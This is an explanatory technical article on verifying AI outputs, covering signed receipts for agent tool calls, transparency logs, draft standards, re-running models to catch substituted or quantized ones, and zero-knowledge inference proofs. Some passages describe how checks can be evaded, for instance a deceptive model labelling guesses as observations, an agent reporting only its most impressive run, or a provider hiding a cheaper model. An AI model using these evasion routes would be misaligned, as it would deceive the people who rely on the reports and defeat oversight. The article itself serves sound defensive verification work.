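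Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" makes the answer clearly contradict the receipt. But a model summarising Alice's emails might get the number right and misrepresent what she wants, and Basu accepts that receipts can miss a subtly misleading paraphrase.

The system also depends on the model to list its claims. Claude models did so about 92 percent of the time, GPT-4 88 percent and models with public weights 85 percent. When the list is missing, NabaOS treats the whole answer as ungrounded. A model trained to deceive could supply the list and label every guess as an observation, which would defeat the check on inferences. The checks on invented calls and wrong counts would still work, because they don't depend on the labels.

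### Who can verify a receipt

Basu's receipts protect a user who trusts the runtime but doubts the model, which is reasonable for someone who runs an agent on their own computer. The receipts don't help a consulting firm's client who receives a report written by the firm's agent, because checking a receipt requires the secret key, and anyone with that key can also forge a receipt. A public-key signature would let the client check the receipt and prove that the firm signed it, but the firm could still sign a receipt for a search it never ran.

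*Inference Receipts* (2026), a proposal from the company Invariant Systems for recording which model and settings produced an output, reports 1,200 attempts to tamper with finished receipts, all of them detected. An honest program had written those receipts, and the proposal explicitly relies on such an "honest emitter". Catching an operator that writes a false receipt in the first place requires an outside audit.

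### Receipts signed by the other side

The runtime usually belongs to the same operator as the agent. Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that an attacker who takes over the operator's machines can therefore produce any receipts they like. Figuera proposes that the service receiving the agent's request, such as the mail provider in the email example, should sign instead. Figuera compares this service to a notary, who is present at a transaction but independent of the person whose acts the record describes.

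The protocol, called Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent's owner gives it a signed token, which authorises it to use certain services and contains a public key for encrypting messages to the owner.
2. The agent sends the mail provider its search together with the token.
3. The provider runs the search and writes a record containing the time, the outcome, a hash of the search and a hash of the results.
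4. The provider encrypts the record with the owner's public key, signs it with its own private key and submits it to a public log.
5. The owner finds the record by looking up the hash of the token, checks the provider's signature and decrypts the record.

The agent can't redirect the records to somebody else, because changing the encryption key in the token would invalidate the token's signature. It also can't forge a record, because it doesn't have the provider's private key. On a laptop, Figuera's program took only about 0.45 milliseconds to make a 467-byte record, not counting the time to send it to a real log.

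Sello's basic record doesn't contain the number of emails, so to check the claim "Alice sent 3 emails", the owner can ask the agent for the full search results, hash them, and compare the hash with the one the provider signed. If the hashes match, the results are unaltered, and the owner can count the emails.

The owner has to trust the provider instead of the operator. A provider that conspires with the operator can sign false records, although a false story is harder to keep consistent if the task involved several independent services. An honest provider can also return and sign incomplete results.

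The main obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. He suggests that regulators could require such records, or that payment systems could make them a condition of payment.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and concludes that none of them has the receiving service sign. Most do sign on the operator's side. However, Figuera's own description of one system, Signet, contradicts that conclusion. Since version 0.4, servers that provide tools to Signet users have signed their responses with their own keys. Sello's novelty lies more in combining such signatures with encryption to the owner and a public log.

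### Signing a model's request and reply

The service an analysis depends on is often the model itself. Software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), and the requests may pass through other companies on the way. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit by Yage Zhang and colleagues of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. Zhang's team identified 17 such services, which had supplied results for 187 research papers. Nearly half of the access points they evaluated failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised.

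AEX extends existing APIs by adding a signed record to each reply. The record contains hashes of the request and the reply. The user's software hashes the request it sent and the reply it received, then compares both hashes with those in the record. If a company in between changed the request or the reply, at least one comparison fails.

A company may have legitimate reasons to add instructions to every request or remove personal data from replies. AEX lets the company sign a statement linking the hash before the change to the hash after it, so the user can trace the original request to the one the model received. Guan points out that the signatures show who made the change, not whether it was reasonable.

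Long replies usually arrive in pieces, which makes it possible for somebody to drop one or cut off the end. AEX guards against this with a chain of hashes:

chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i–1) ‖ H_i)

H_i is the hash of piece i together with its position, and ‖ joins two strings. The chain starts from a value that depends on the request, and the signer signs the last value. Removing, adding or swapping a piece changes every value after it. If the connection breaks before the last signed value arrives, the software can show the user that the reply is incomplete.

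Anyone with the request, the reply and the record can confirm that the signer linked that reply to that request. Guan notes that the record does not establish, among other things, whether the reply is true, which weights produced it or whether the provider added a hidden prompt. A reseller that swaps in a cheaper model can still produce valid records by signing the replies itself. Users are protected against this only if they insist on a signature from the company that developed the model.

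Guan encourages AEX users to include a random value in the request hash, partly to stop observers from guessing a short request. But the signer returns the random value in the same record as the hash, so anyone who sees the whole record can check guesses by hashing them with that value. The value does prevent observers from noticing that two users sent the same request.

Guan tested AEX on one computer with a simulator in place of a model. All 100 timed runs passed, and checking a reply typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. The tests show that the protocol works as designed, but not how well it would work with real providers, whose systems may differ in small ways that change a hash.

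### What a public log can detect

An operator that signs its own receipts can delete an inconvenient one. A transparency log is meant to prevent this. The log's operator puts all the entries into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. When the tree grows, the log's operator can give a short proof that the old entries are unchanged and new ones were added only at the end. Independent organisations called witnesses check and sign the roots, which makes it hard for the log's operator to show different people different versions of the log. Browser makers have relied on such logs for years to catch fraudulently issued website certificates.

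The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on logs for supply chains called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published as a standards document in March 2026, sets out the group's general design. An issuer signs a statement and registers it in a log, which returns a proof, called a receipt, that the statement is in the tree.

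Each log has its own rules for accepting statements. Microsoft, which runs a log for software signatures, describes rules that check a statement's format and restrict who may submit one. These rules would not stop an authorised issuer from registering a false statement.

Omission is the hardest problem for an AI-generated analysis. An agent could run the same analysis twenty times with different settings and report only the most impressive result. If the firm has logged all twenty runs, it can't later remove the other nineteen without changing the root. A client who looks at the log will see that the reported result was one of twenty.

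The client may not see all twenty, however. Figuera describes a log that holds twenty matching records and returns only ten when the owner asks. Each of the ten has a valid inclusion proof, but these proofs give no information about the other ten. The owner can get around this by downloading the entire log, or by having services submit each record to several logs and querying them all. A log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, which would at least make a false answer traceable to the log.

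None of this helps if the firm never logged the other nineteen runs. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, notes that finding such an omission requires comparing the receipts with a record that their issuer did not produce. For example, a bill from the computing provider might show that the firm paid for twenty runs. Figuera suggests, but has not built, a system in which certain services could send the owner a signed record at regular intervals, whether or not the agent has used them, so that a gap would reveal interference. An agent that used a tool outside the system would still leave no gap.

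### The draft standards for AI receipts

Anyone can submit a proposal to the IETF as an Internet-Draft. A draft expires after six months unless its author updates it, and the IETF asks people to cite drafts only as work in progress. When a working group adopts a draft, its file name begins with "draft-ietf". An individual proposal has its author's surname in place of "ietf". *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) is an adopted draft that describes how software communicates with a SCITT log.

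The drafts by Chueayen, Gomes Marques (*Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, 2026) and Dawkins (*A SCITT Profile for EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Receipts*, 2026) are all individual proposals. Dawkins's draft has "SCITT Working Group" at the top of its first page, but authors write that heading themselves, and the file name begins with "draft-dawkins", which marks it as an individual draft.

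| Draft | What a receipt records | Evidence of the date | Signing keys | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chueayen | Whether an operator let a request through to a model | The issuer's own clock | Leaves out distribution, replacement and revocation | 9 February 2027 |
| Gomes Marques | Whether a policy allowed an agent's action | A trusted timestamp or OpenTimestamps | Supplies the keys along with the receipts | May version expired on 2 December 2026; a later version exists |
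| Dawkins | That AI generated some content, a person reviewed it, or a chatbot user received a notice | A public log | Recommends replacement and revocation without a procedure | 25 November 2026 |

The drafts differ in how much a reader could learn from their receipts about an AI-written report. Chueayen's receipt includes a hash of the request but none of the reply, so it can't connect a report to the request that produced it. Gomes Marques requires a hash of the recorded action and links each receipt to the one before. An operator must also keep the underlying data for as long as the relevant law requires, because an auditor can do little with a hash once the data is gone.

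Common software in Python, Go and Java can write the same fractional number as different strings of characters, so two programs may compute different hashes from the same receipt even when nobody has tampered with it. Gomes Marques discusses this problem at length and bans ordinary fractional numbers from any data that goes into a hash. Programmers have to write them as text or as a pair of whole numbers instead. Chueayen allows ordinary fractional numbers but sets separate rules for writing them.

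Key handling is a more serious gap. A receipt in Chueayen's format includes a public key, but a forger can sign a false receipt with a new private key and include the matching public key. The verifier must therefore already know the issuer's real key, and Chueayen leaves open how the verifier would get it. In Gomes Marques's design, operators deliver the keys, the receipts and a record of who owns each key in one "audit pack". A regulator who receives all of these from the firm under investigation would want to confirm the keys independently.

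Revoking a key means announcing that people should no longer trust it, usually because somebody has stolen it. A thief who steals a firm's key in 2028 can sign a receipt with a 2026 date, and nothing in Chueayen's format would distinguish it from the firm's real receipts from that year. Chueayen acknowledges the problem and leaves it to other mechanisms. Under Sello's rule, the owner rejects any receipt that entered the public log after the revocation took effect, whatever date the signer wrote. Receipts that a thief logs between the theft and the revocation still pass.

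### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Dawkins's draft is meant to help companies comply with the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission, companies that put AI systems on the market (providers) must make sure that people know when they are interacting with one, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Organisations that use the systems (deployers) must tell people about deepfakes and about the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must also disclose when AI wrote a published text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

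Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, a deadline that has now passed. Providers that fail to mark content face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

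The rules also cover agents. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, states that an agent must be able to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, and must do so in every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it seeks authorisation. This duty to inform the people the agent deals with doesn't require the operator to give anyone a signed record of the agent's tool calls. Gomes Marques relies on other parts of the Act for that purpose, chiefly Article 12 on record-keeping and Article 26 on the duties of deployers.

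The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by independent experts, gives more detail on marking. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the final version. Providers attach signed and time-stamped metadata to content that can carry it. Plain text can't carry metadata, so providers watermark any text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) with a pattern that software can detect. Logging generated content is optional. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, considers C2PA, a format for signed metadata in media files, the only existing technology that meets the metadata requirements.

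For Dawkins's receipt, the deployer instead registers a hash of the content in a public log, along with a standard marker. Dawkins's claim that the marker satisfies the requirement for machine-readable marking is doubtful. The draft only recommends putting the marker in or next to the content, so a text can circulate without one. The hash identifies only exact copies, so a paragraph pasted from a report into an email will have no match in the log. In addition, the duty to mark content falls on the provider, but the receipt comes from the deployer.

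Dawkins also defines a receipt for human review, which a deployer could use to show that a text on a matter of public interest is exempt from disclosure. If the deployer claims a "substantial edit", the hash of the reviewed text must differ from the hash of the original. Identical hashes would disprove the claim, but a different hash proves very little, because moving one comma changes it. Deployers who follow the Code don't need such receipts. Freshfields notes that they have to name the person with editorial responsibility and document how their organisation reviews texts, but don't have to record each review.

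## Re-running a language model to check that it produced a given text

Anyone with model M's weights can check a receipt that attributes a text to M by running M on the same input and comparing its output with the text. They don't need to trust whoever signed the receipt. If the operator ran a cheaper model instead, the two texts should differ.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes cryptographic proofs that would make re-running unnecessary, lists many shortcuts an operator can take: using a smaller model or less precise weights, skipping layers, shortening the input, and reusing replies to similar questions. All of them save money and are hard to notice in the text.

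A successful re-run is good evidence that the stated model produced the text from the stated input, but not that the text is true. The verifier needs the exact input, including any hidden instructions the operator added and, for an agent, every tool result. Re-running can confirm how the model responded to those results, but not that the tools returned them.

### Why an honest re-run can produce different text

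A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token at random, favoring those with higher logits. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so a re-run should produce identical text.

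Re-running a language model on the same input often doesn't reproduce the same text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies.

The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order still affects the last ones.

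The order in which a language model adds numbers depends partly on how busy the server is. The server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and its software chooses the fastest routine, called a kernel, for a batch of that size. Different kernels can add the same numbers in different orders, as can different chips or software versions. A customer's reply may therefore depend on how many other requests arrived at the same time.

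In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through two models at three levels of traffic, with the temperature at zero. The wording of the solution changed on 484 problems for Llama-3.1-70B and on 790 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The final answer changed on 16 and 33 problems, respectively.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often a model's choice of token changes with batch size. They compared runs at several batch sizes with a reference run that does not depend on batch size. They stopped counting at the first difference in each reply, because after that the model is continuing a different text. Across five models and three sets of mathematics and programming problems, between 0.32 and 1.27 percent of tokens changed. Most changes happened where two tokens were nearly tied. For four of the five models, the alternative token was always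 among the top three candidates.

Small rates add up over a long reply. If each token has a 0.5 percent chance of flipping, and flips are independent, the chance of reproducing a 300-token reply exactly is

0.995^300 ≈ 0.22.

At the lowest flip rate Chu and colleagues measured, a re-run has a 38 percent chance of producing identical text, and at the highest it has a 2 percent chance. These figures are only a rough guide, because near-ties are common in some texts and rare in others, so flips aren't independent. Still, a verifier who insisted on identical text would reject most honest operators.

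### How DiFR scores each token

Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by feeding the operator's reply into the model instead of generating a second one. At each position, their verifier checks which token the model would have chosen given the operator's preceding text. A flip then affects only one position instead of everything after it. The check is also faster than generating a reply because the model can process all the tokens at once, typically with three to five times the throughput.

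Random sampling is a separate obstacle. At an ordinary temperature many different tokens are legitimate, which gives a dishonest operator plenty of room. But a computer's random numbers come from a formula, and anyone who starts the formula from the same value, the seed, gets the same numbers. Much inference software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

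Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and g_i is the random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which makes this procedure equivalent to ordinary sampling. If the operator and the verifier share a seed, they get the same values of g_i, and only rounding can make their totals differ.

Suppose the next token is either "grew", with a logit of 5.00, or "expanded", with 4.20. The temperature is 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.30 for "grew" and 1.40 for "expanded". Adding these to the logits gives 5.30 and 5.60, so the operator's software writes "expanded". The verifier's chip rounds differently and gets logits of 5.02 and 4.19, but "expanded" still has the higher total, 5.59 against 5.32.

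The score for a token, which Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR, is the verifier's highest total minus its total for the token the operator reported. In the example, the score is zero. If the operator had reported "grew", it would be 5.59 − 5.32 = 0.27. In honest runs of the two smaller models tested, only about one token in a thousand scored that high. Tokens that the sampling settings exclude as too unlikely would get an infinite score, so the method caps every score.

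The seed has to come from the customer, or at least be fixed before the operator starts. Otherwise the operator could try many seeds and hand over the most convenient reply, and that reply would still pass the check.

### Setting a threshold and catching a cheaper model

To decide how high a score is suspicious, the verifier first runs the approved configuration on trusted machines and records the scores that rounding alone produces. It averages them over batches of tokens and sets a threshold that these averages rarely exceed. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of at most 1 percent.

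The experiments tested three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 2,000 prompts with replies of up to 512 tokens. The runs without a deliberate fault used two types of chip, one or four chips at a time, and two software packages. The other runs each had one deliberate fault, such as the wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

The fault with the clearest commercial motive is quantization, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. The weights normally take 16 bits each, so a 4-bit model needs about a quarter of the memory and is cheaper to run. But four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the model's logits are slightly off. The difference is hard to spot at any single token because 92 or 93 percent of the time, the 4-bit models still picked the same token as the original.

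Karvonen and colleagues report their results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a random batch from the faulty system gets a higher score than a random honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. These are the figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 |
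|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The cache holds the model's intermediate results for the text so far. Storing it in 8 bits is a milder way to save memory than storing the weights in 4 bits.

Three hundred tokens is about 225 English words, so a single page is enough to detect a 4-bit model. The AUC slightly overstates how easy this is, because it covers every threshold, including ones with many false alarms. The AUC for 300 tokens falls from 0.999 to 0.977 when only thresholds with less than 1 percent false alarms are counted. At 1,000 tokens, both figures round to 1.

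The small change in temperature was much harder to detect, partly because the honest runs of this model varied so much. One of the two software packages differed from the other about as much as the 8-bit cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group. Somebody has to decide which differences count as harmless, because that can't be determined from the statistics. When the operator and verifier used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

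The main baseline was cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely the operator's tokens are under the verifier's model. It needs no shared seed, and it detected the change in temperature better than Token-DiFR did, but it needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect quantization. It is also easy to fool. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average cross-entropy matched the original's, cross-entropy did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

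Averaging is a poor way to find a single altered figure. If somebody changes 5.7 to 6.7 in an otherwise genuine reply, one token gets a high score, and the cap limits its effect on the average. A verifier looking for edits would do better to examine the highest scores. Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar method to detect a bug that made 1 percent of tokens random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the plain average missed the mildest version of the bug, but a score based only on the most extreme tokens detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

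In November 2025 they also checked five companies that offered Llama-3.1-8B to the public, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each at a temperature of zero, which makes a shared seed unnecessary. Groq's replies were close to those of the 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra turned out to be using an older conversation template with different hidden instructions, so a larger difference was not necessarily a sign of cheating. A company could also cheat and still pass this test by running the full model only for requests at temperature zero.

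### Fingerprints of a model's intermediate values

Token-DiFR provides almost no information about a token when the operator and the verifier both pick it. The model's intermediate values, called activations, contain more information, because quantization changes them even when the chosen token stays the same. But each token has thousands of activations, too many to send with every reply. An ordinary hash of them would be short enough to send, but it would change completely if rounding altered a single digit.

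*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. Every 32 tokens, the operator records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, because large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. A polynomial of degree 127 can pass through any 128 points, so the operator sends its 128 coefficients instead of the positions and values. The coefficients take 256 bytes, and a number needed for decoding brings the fingerprint to 258 bytes, compared with 768 for storing the positions and values directly.

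The verifier runs the model on the finished text and compares the largest activations with those in the operator's fingerprint. Computers store each number as a rough size and a string of digits. The verifier accepts the fingerprint if the rough sizes differ for at most 38 of the 128 values and the digits are close on average. In TOPLOC's tests, the rough sizes never differed for more than 28 values between honest runs on different chips and software. They differed for at least 67 values when an instruction to praise tacos was secretly added, and for at least 125 when another model was used. TOPLOC classified every case in these tests correctly.

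The differences were much smaller between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same model, and Ong and colleagues doubt that TOPLOC can reliably tell them apart unless the operator and verifier have the same equipment. They also expect it to have trouble detecting small changes to a prompt or slight retraining.

Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations differently. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has far fewer rows than columns. The operator multiplies its list of activations a by P and sends the result. The verifier does the same with its own list â and computes the distance between the two:

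d = ‖Pa – Pâ‖

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection roughly preserves distances, so lists that are far apart usually stay far apart after compression. With this method, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The method needed 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Neither fingerprint shows how the operator chose the words. Someone could write a paragraph by hand, run the right model over it, and send valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves an operator little money, since it still has to run the full model, but running a model over finished text is several times cheaper than generating text with it. An operator could therefore generate the text with a small model and use the large one only for the fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. Token-DiFR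 can in principle, because the small model's words would often differ from those the large model would produce with the given seed.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in training a model partly on text generated by untrusted computers around the world. Validators checked the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated the text. The computers' owners received rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work, and did not know in advance which batches the validators would check.

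### Making inference repeatable

Statistical thresholds become unnecessary if the operator can make inference exactly repeatable. Operators usually do this with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. This rules out some of the fastest kernels. According to Xin and colleagues, the repeatable modes of two popular inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of eleven requests in which only one needed repeatable output. Switching the whole batch to batch-invariant kernels cut its throughput by 56 percent.

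Newer methods slow the model down much less. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already repeatable, and that outputs vary because software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few settings that determine the choice of kernel, which adds 4 to 17 percent to the time per token. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the batch the same shape, which adds 5.4 to 6.9 percent. Chu and colleagues recompute only the tokens where the top two candidates are close, which was 19 percent of tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. This made replies fully repeatable in their tests and added 29 percent to the running time, compared with 65 percent for checking every token.

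Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software is usually repeatable if the operator gives the verifier a record of the chip type, the exact weights, how the model was divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in the batch at each step. The contents of the other requests made no difference. A few kernels for quantized weights were not repeatable because they add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

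The verifier can use a different kind of chip from the operator's. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values from part of a small Qwen model. The program is slow, but a verifier can check a random sample of replies. If an operator misreports one reply in a thousand, a verifier who checks 3,200 replies has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that was misreported.

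If a re-run is exactly repeatable, a single wrong digit fails the check. But the match holds only for one combination of model, hardware and settings. Large services often mix several types of chip, so Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers will still need statistical tests.

### Auditing a model whose weights are secret

All these checks require the verifier to have the model's weights. If the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the checks. The weights of the leading commercial models are secret, so an outsider needs either a trusted party with access to them or the provider's cooperation.

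Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose a form of cooperation that keeps the weights secret:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights of the model it advertises.
2. With each reply, it sends a commitment to the logits it computed along the way.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving a reply, the auditor asks for proof.
4. The provider recomputes the logits at high precision for the same tokens, and proves how far they are from the ones it committed to.

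The prototype does the recomputation in a protected area of the processor, where it takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. The provider can tolerate this slowdown because it has to prove only a tiny share of its replies. Recording and committing to the logits slows the normal service by 1 percent or less.

To compare two sets of logits, Guo and colleagues use a distance that runs from 0, when their token probabilities are identical, to 1, when they have no likely tokens in common. When Llama3-70B was run as claimed, 0.017 percent of distances were above 0.1. The share rose to 1.7 percent for an 8-bit version of the model, and to 11 percent when the team secretly substituted the much smaller Llama3-8B. The auditor flags a reply if it contains too many large distances.

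The flag caught 42 to 99 percent of replies from substituted models but only 1.3 to 10.3 percent of replies from 8-bit versions. None of the honest replies triggered it, and Guo and colleagues estimate a false alarm rate below one in 100,000 by extrapolating from a few thousand of them. For a client who wants to know whether one particular report came from the full model, a detection rate of a few percent is nearly useless. It can still expose a provider that cheats regularly. Suppose the provider uses a cheaper version for a tenth of its requests, and the auditor recognises one in a hundred of those. The number of audits needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one flag is

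ln(0.05) / ln(1 – 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000.

To protect honest providers from false alarms, Guo and colleagues would tolerate up to three flags a day. With that allowance, 3,000 audits would expose the cheating provider on about 35 percent of days, and its chance of going a month without being exposed would be around two in a million. A provider that cheated on only one request in a thousand would be much harder to catch, because the auditor would need about 300,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of a single flag.

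Without the provider's help, a customer can only study the replies. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in AI services, describes a statistical test that compares a service's replies with samples from a trusted copy of the model. With ten samples per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model about 77 percent of the time. If the weights are secret, the customer has no trusted copy and can only compare new replies with earlier ones. This may show that the model has changed, but not whether it was ever the one advertised.

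## Zero-knowledge proofs that a given model produced a reply: FlashProve

Customers can't re-run a model whose weights are secret, but the provider can publish a commitment to the weights and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each reply. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs that a given model produced a reply were practical only for models much smaller than the ones people use. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a research prototype that can produce these proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion weights.

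### Catching one wrong number

Freivalds' test shows how such a proof can take little computation to check. It uses a random column v to check the product of two tables of numbers. Let A be the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a prover claims it is the table C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

The verifier compares A(Bv) with Cv. With v = (1, 1):

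- Bv = (11, 15)
- A(Bv) = (41, 93)
- Cv = (41, 94)

The second entries differ, so C is wrong. With v = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the verifier misses the error. The false 51 makes the second entry of Cv too large by v₂, the second number in v, so the test misses the error only when v₂ is zero. That happens half the time if the verifier picks v₂ at random from zero and one.

Repeating the test reduces the risk, but choosing v from a larger set takes less computation. If v₂ can be any whole number from 0 to p – 1, the chance of missing the error is 1/p. To keep the numbers from growing without limit, proof systems work in a finite field. In the simplest kind, p is a prime and the computer replaces every result with its remainder after division by p. If p is 7, for example, 3 × 4 = 12 becomes 5.

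Sable, a proof system that the company MoonMath.ai also released in November, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. It combines four numbers of that size into each random value (Solberg, 2026), which gives about 2^124 possibilities, too many for a cheat to have a realistic hope of guessing the right one.

Freivalds' test has a drawback here, because the verifier needs all three tables. In a language model, one of them contains the secret weights.

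### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992, lets the verifier check a long sum while looking at almost none of the numbers in it. The disputed entry is a short sum. It comes from the second row of A, (3, 4), and the second column of B, (6, 8):

3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 18 + 32 = 50.

First, turn each pair of numbers into a straight line. The line a(x) = 3 + x has the value 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1, and b(x) = 6 + 2x has the values 6 and 8. Multiplying them gives

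g(x) = (3 + x)(6 + 2x) = 18 + 12x + 2x²,

and the entry is g(0) + g(1). A prover who claims 51 then has to get through three steps:

1. The prover sends a formula s(x), supposedly g(x), with no power higher than x².
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 51. The real g gives 50, so the prover has to send something else, such as s(x) = 18 + 13x + 2x², which gives 18 + 33 = 51.
3. The verifier picks a random value of x, say 5, and compares s(5) with a(5) × b(5). The first is 133 and the second is 8 × 16 = 128, so the verifier rejects the claim.

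Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of x, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/p.

This takes more work than adding directly when the sum has only two products, but it saves work on longer sums. The prover and verifier number the products in binary and use one variable for each binary digit. Each round replaces one variable with a random value, which halves the length of the sum left to check. Twelve rounds reduce a sum of 4,096 products to a single product. A random combination of all the entries, much like the one in Freivalds' test, turns a whole table into one such sum.

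After the last round, the verifier needs one value from each of the two extended lists, like a(5) and b(5) in the example. If one list consists of weights, the verifier can't compute that list's value and has to get it from the prover in a way that rules out cheating.

### From one sum to a whole model

FlashProve and Sable both use hashes to build their commitments to the weights. Before hashing the weights, the prover encodes them as a longer list with a Reed–Solomon error-correcting code. Sable's code doubles the length, so two different sets of weights produce lists that differ in more than half of their positions, even if only one weight has changed. The prover puts the encoded list into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. Later, when the prover states a value calculated from the weights, the verifier tests it against the tree at random positions. Sable's verifier makes 153 of these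 queries.

The proof works backward through the model. It reduces a claim about the next token's scores to a claim about the last layer's weights and inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the same procedure repeats, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier can read.

Some steps in a language model don't reduce to adding and multiplying. One of them is softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) lists the usual techniques: sum-check for the linear layers and lookup tables for softmax and similar functions. The prover and verifier agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose each pair is written as a single number. If the prover used the pairs f₁, f₂, … and the table contains t₁, t₂, …, with m₁, m₂, … counting how often each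 one came up, then

1/(X – f₁) + 1/(X – f₂) + … = m₁/(X – t₁) + m₂/(X – t₂) + …

for any X. A pair that isn't in the table adds a fraction on the left that nothing on the right can cancel, so testing the equation at one random X almost certainly exposes it.

In a finite field with p = 7, the numbers 50 and 57 have the same remainder, so a prover could swap one for the other unless the proof also limits the size of the numbers. The lookup equation has a similar weakness. If a prover uses the same false pair exactly p times, the fractions add up to p/(X – f), which is zero because p counts as zero in the field. This could happen in Sable, which makes about 108 billion lookups for 4,096 tokens, some fifty times its prime. Solberg avoids the problem by splitting the lookups into 103 groups, each with fewer than p lookups.

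So far, the verifier has had to send random values to the prover. The Fiat–Shamir method removes this step. The prover hashes everything it has produced up to that point and uses the result as the next random value. The prover can't tailor a message to suit that value, because changing the message changes the hash. Anyone can later repeat the hashing and check the finished proof.

The drawback is that a cheat can now retry in private until a lucky value appears, so the chance of success on each attempt must be far smaller than in a live exchange. Solberg puts that chance at 2^–103 for Sable. At a trillion attempts a second, a cheat would need roughly 300 billion years to succeed.

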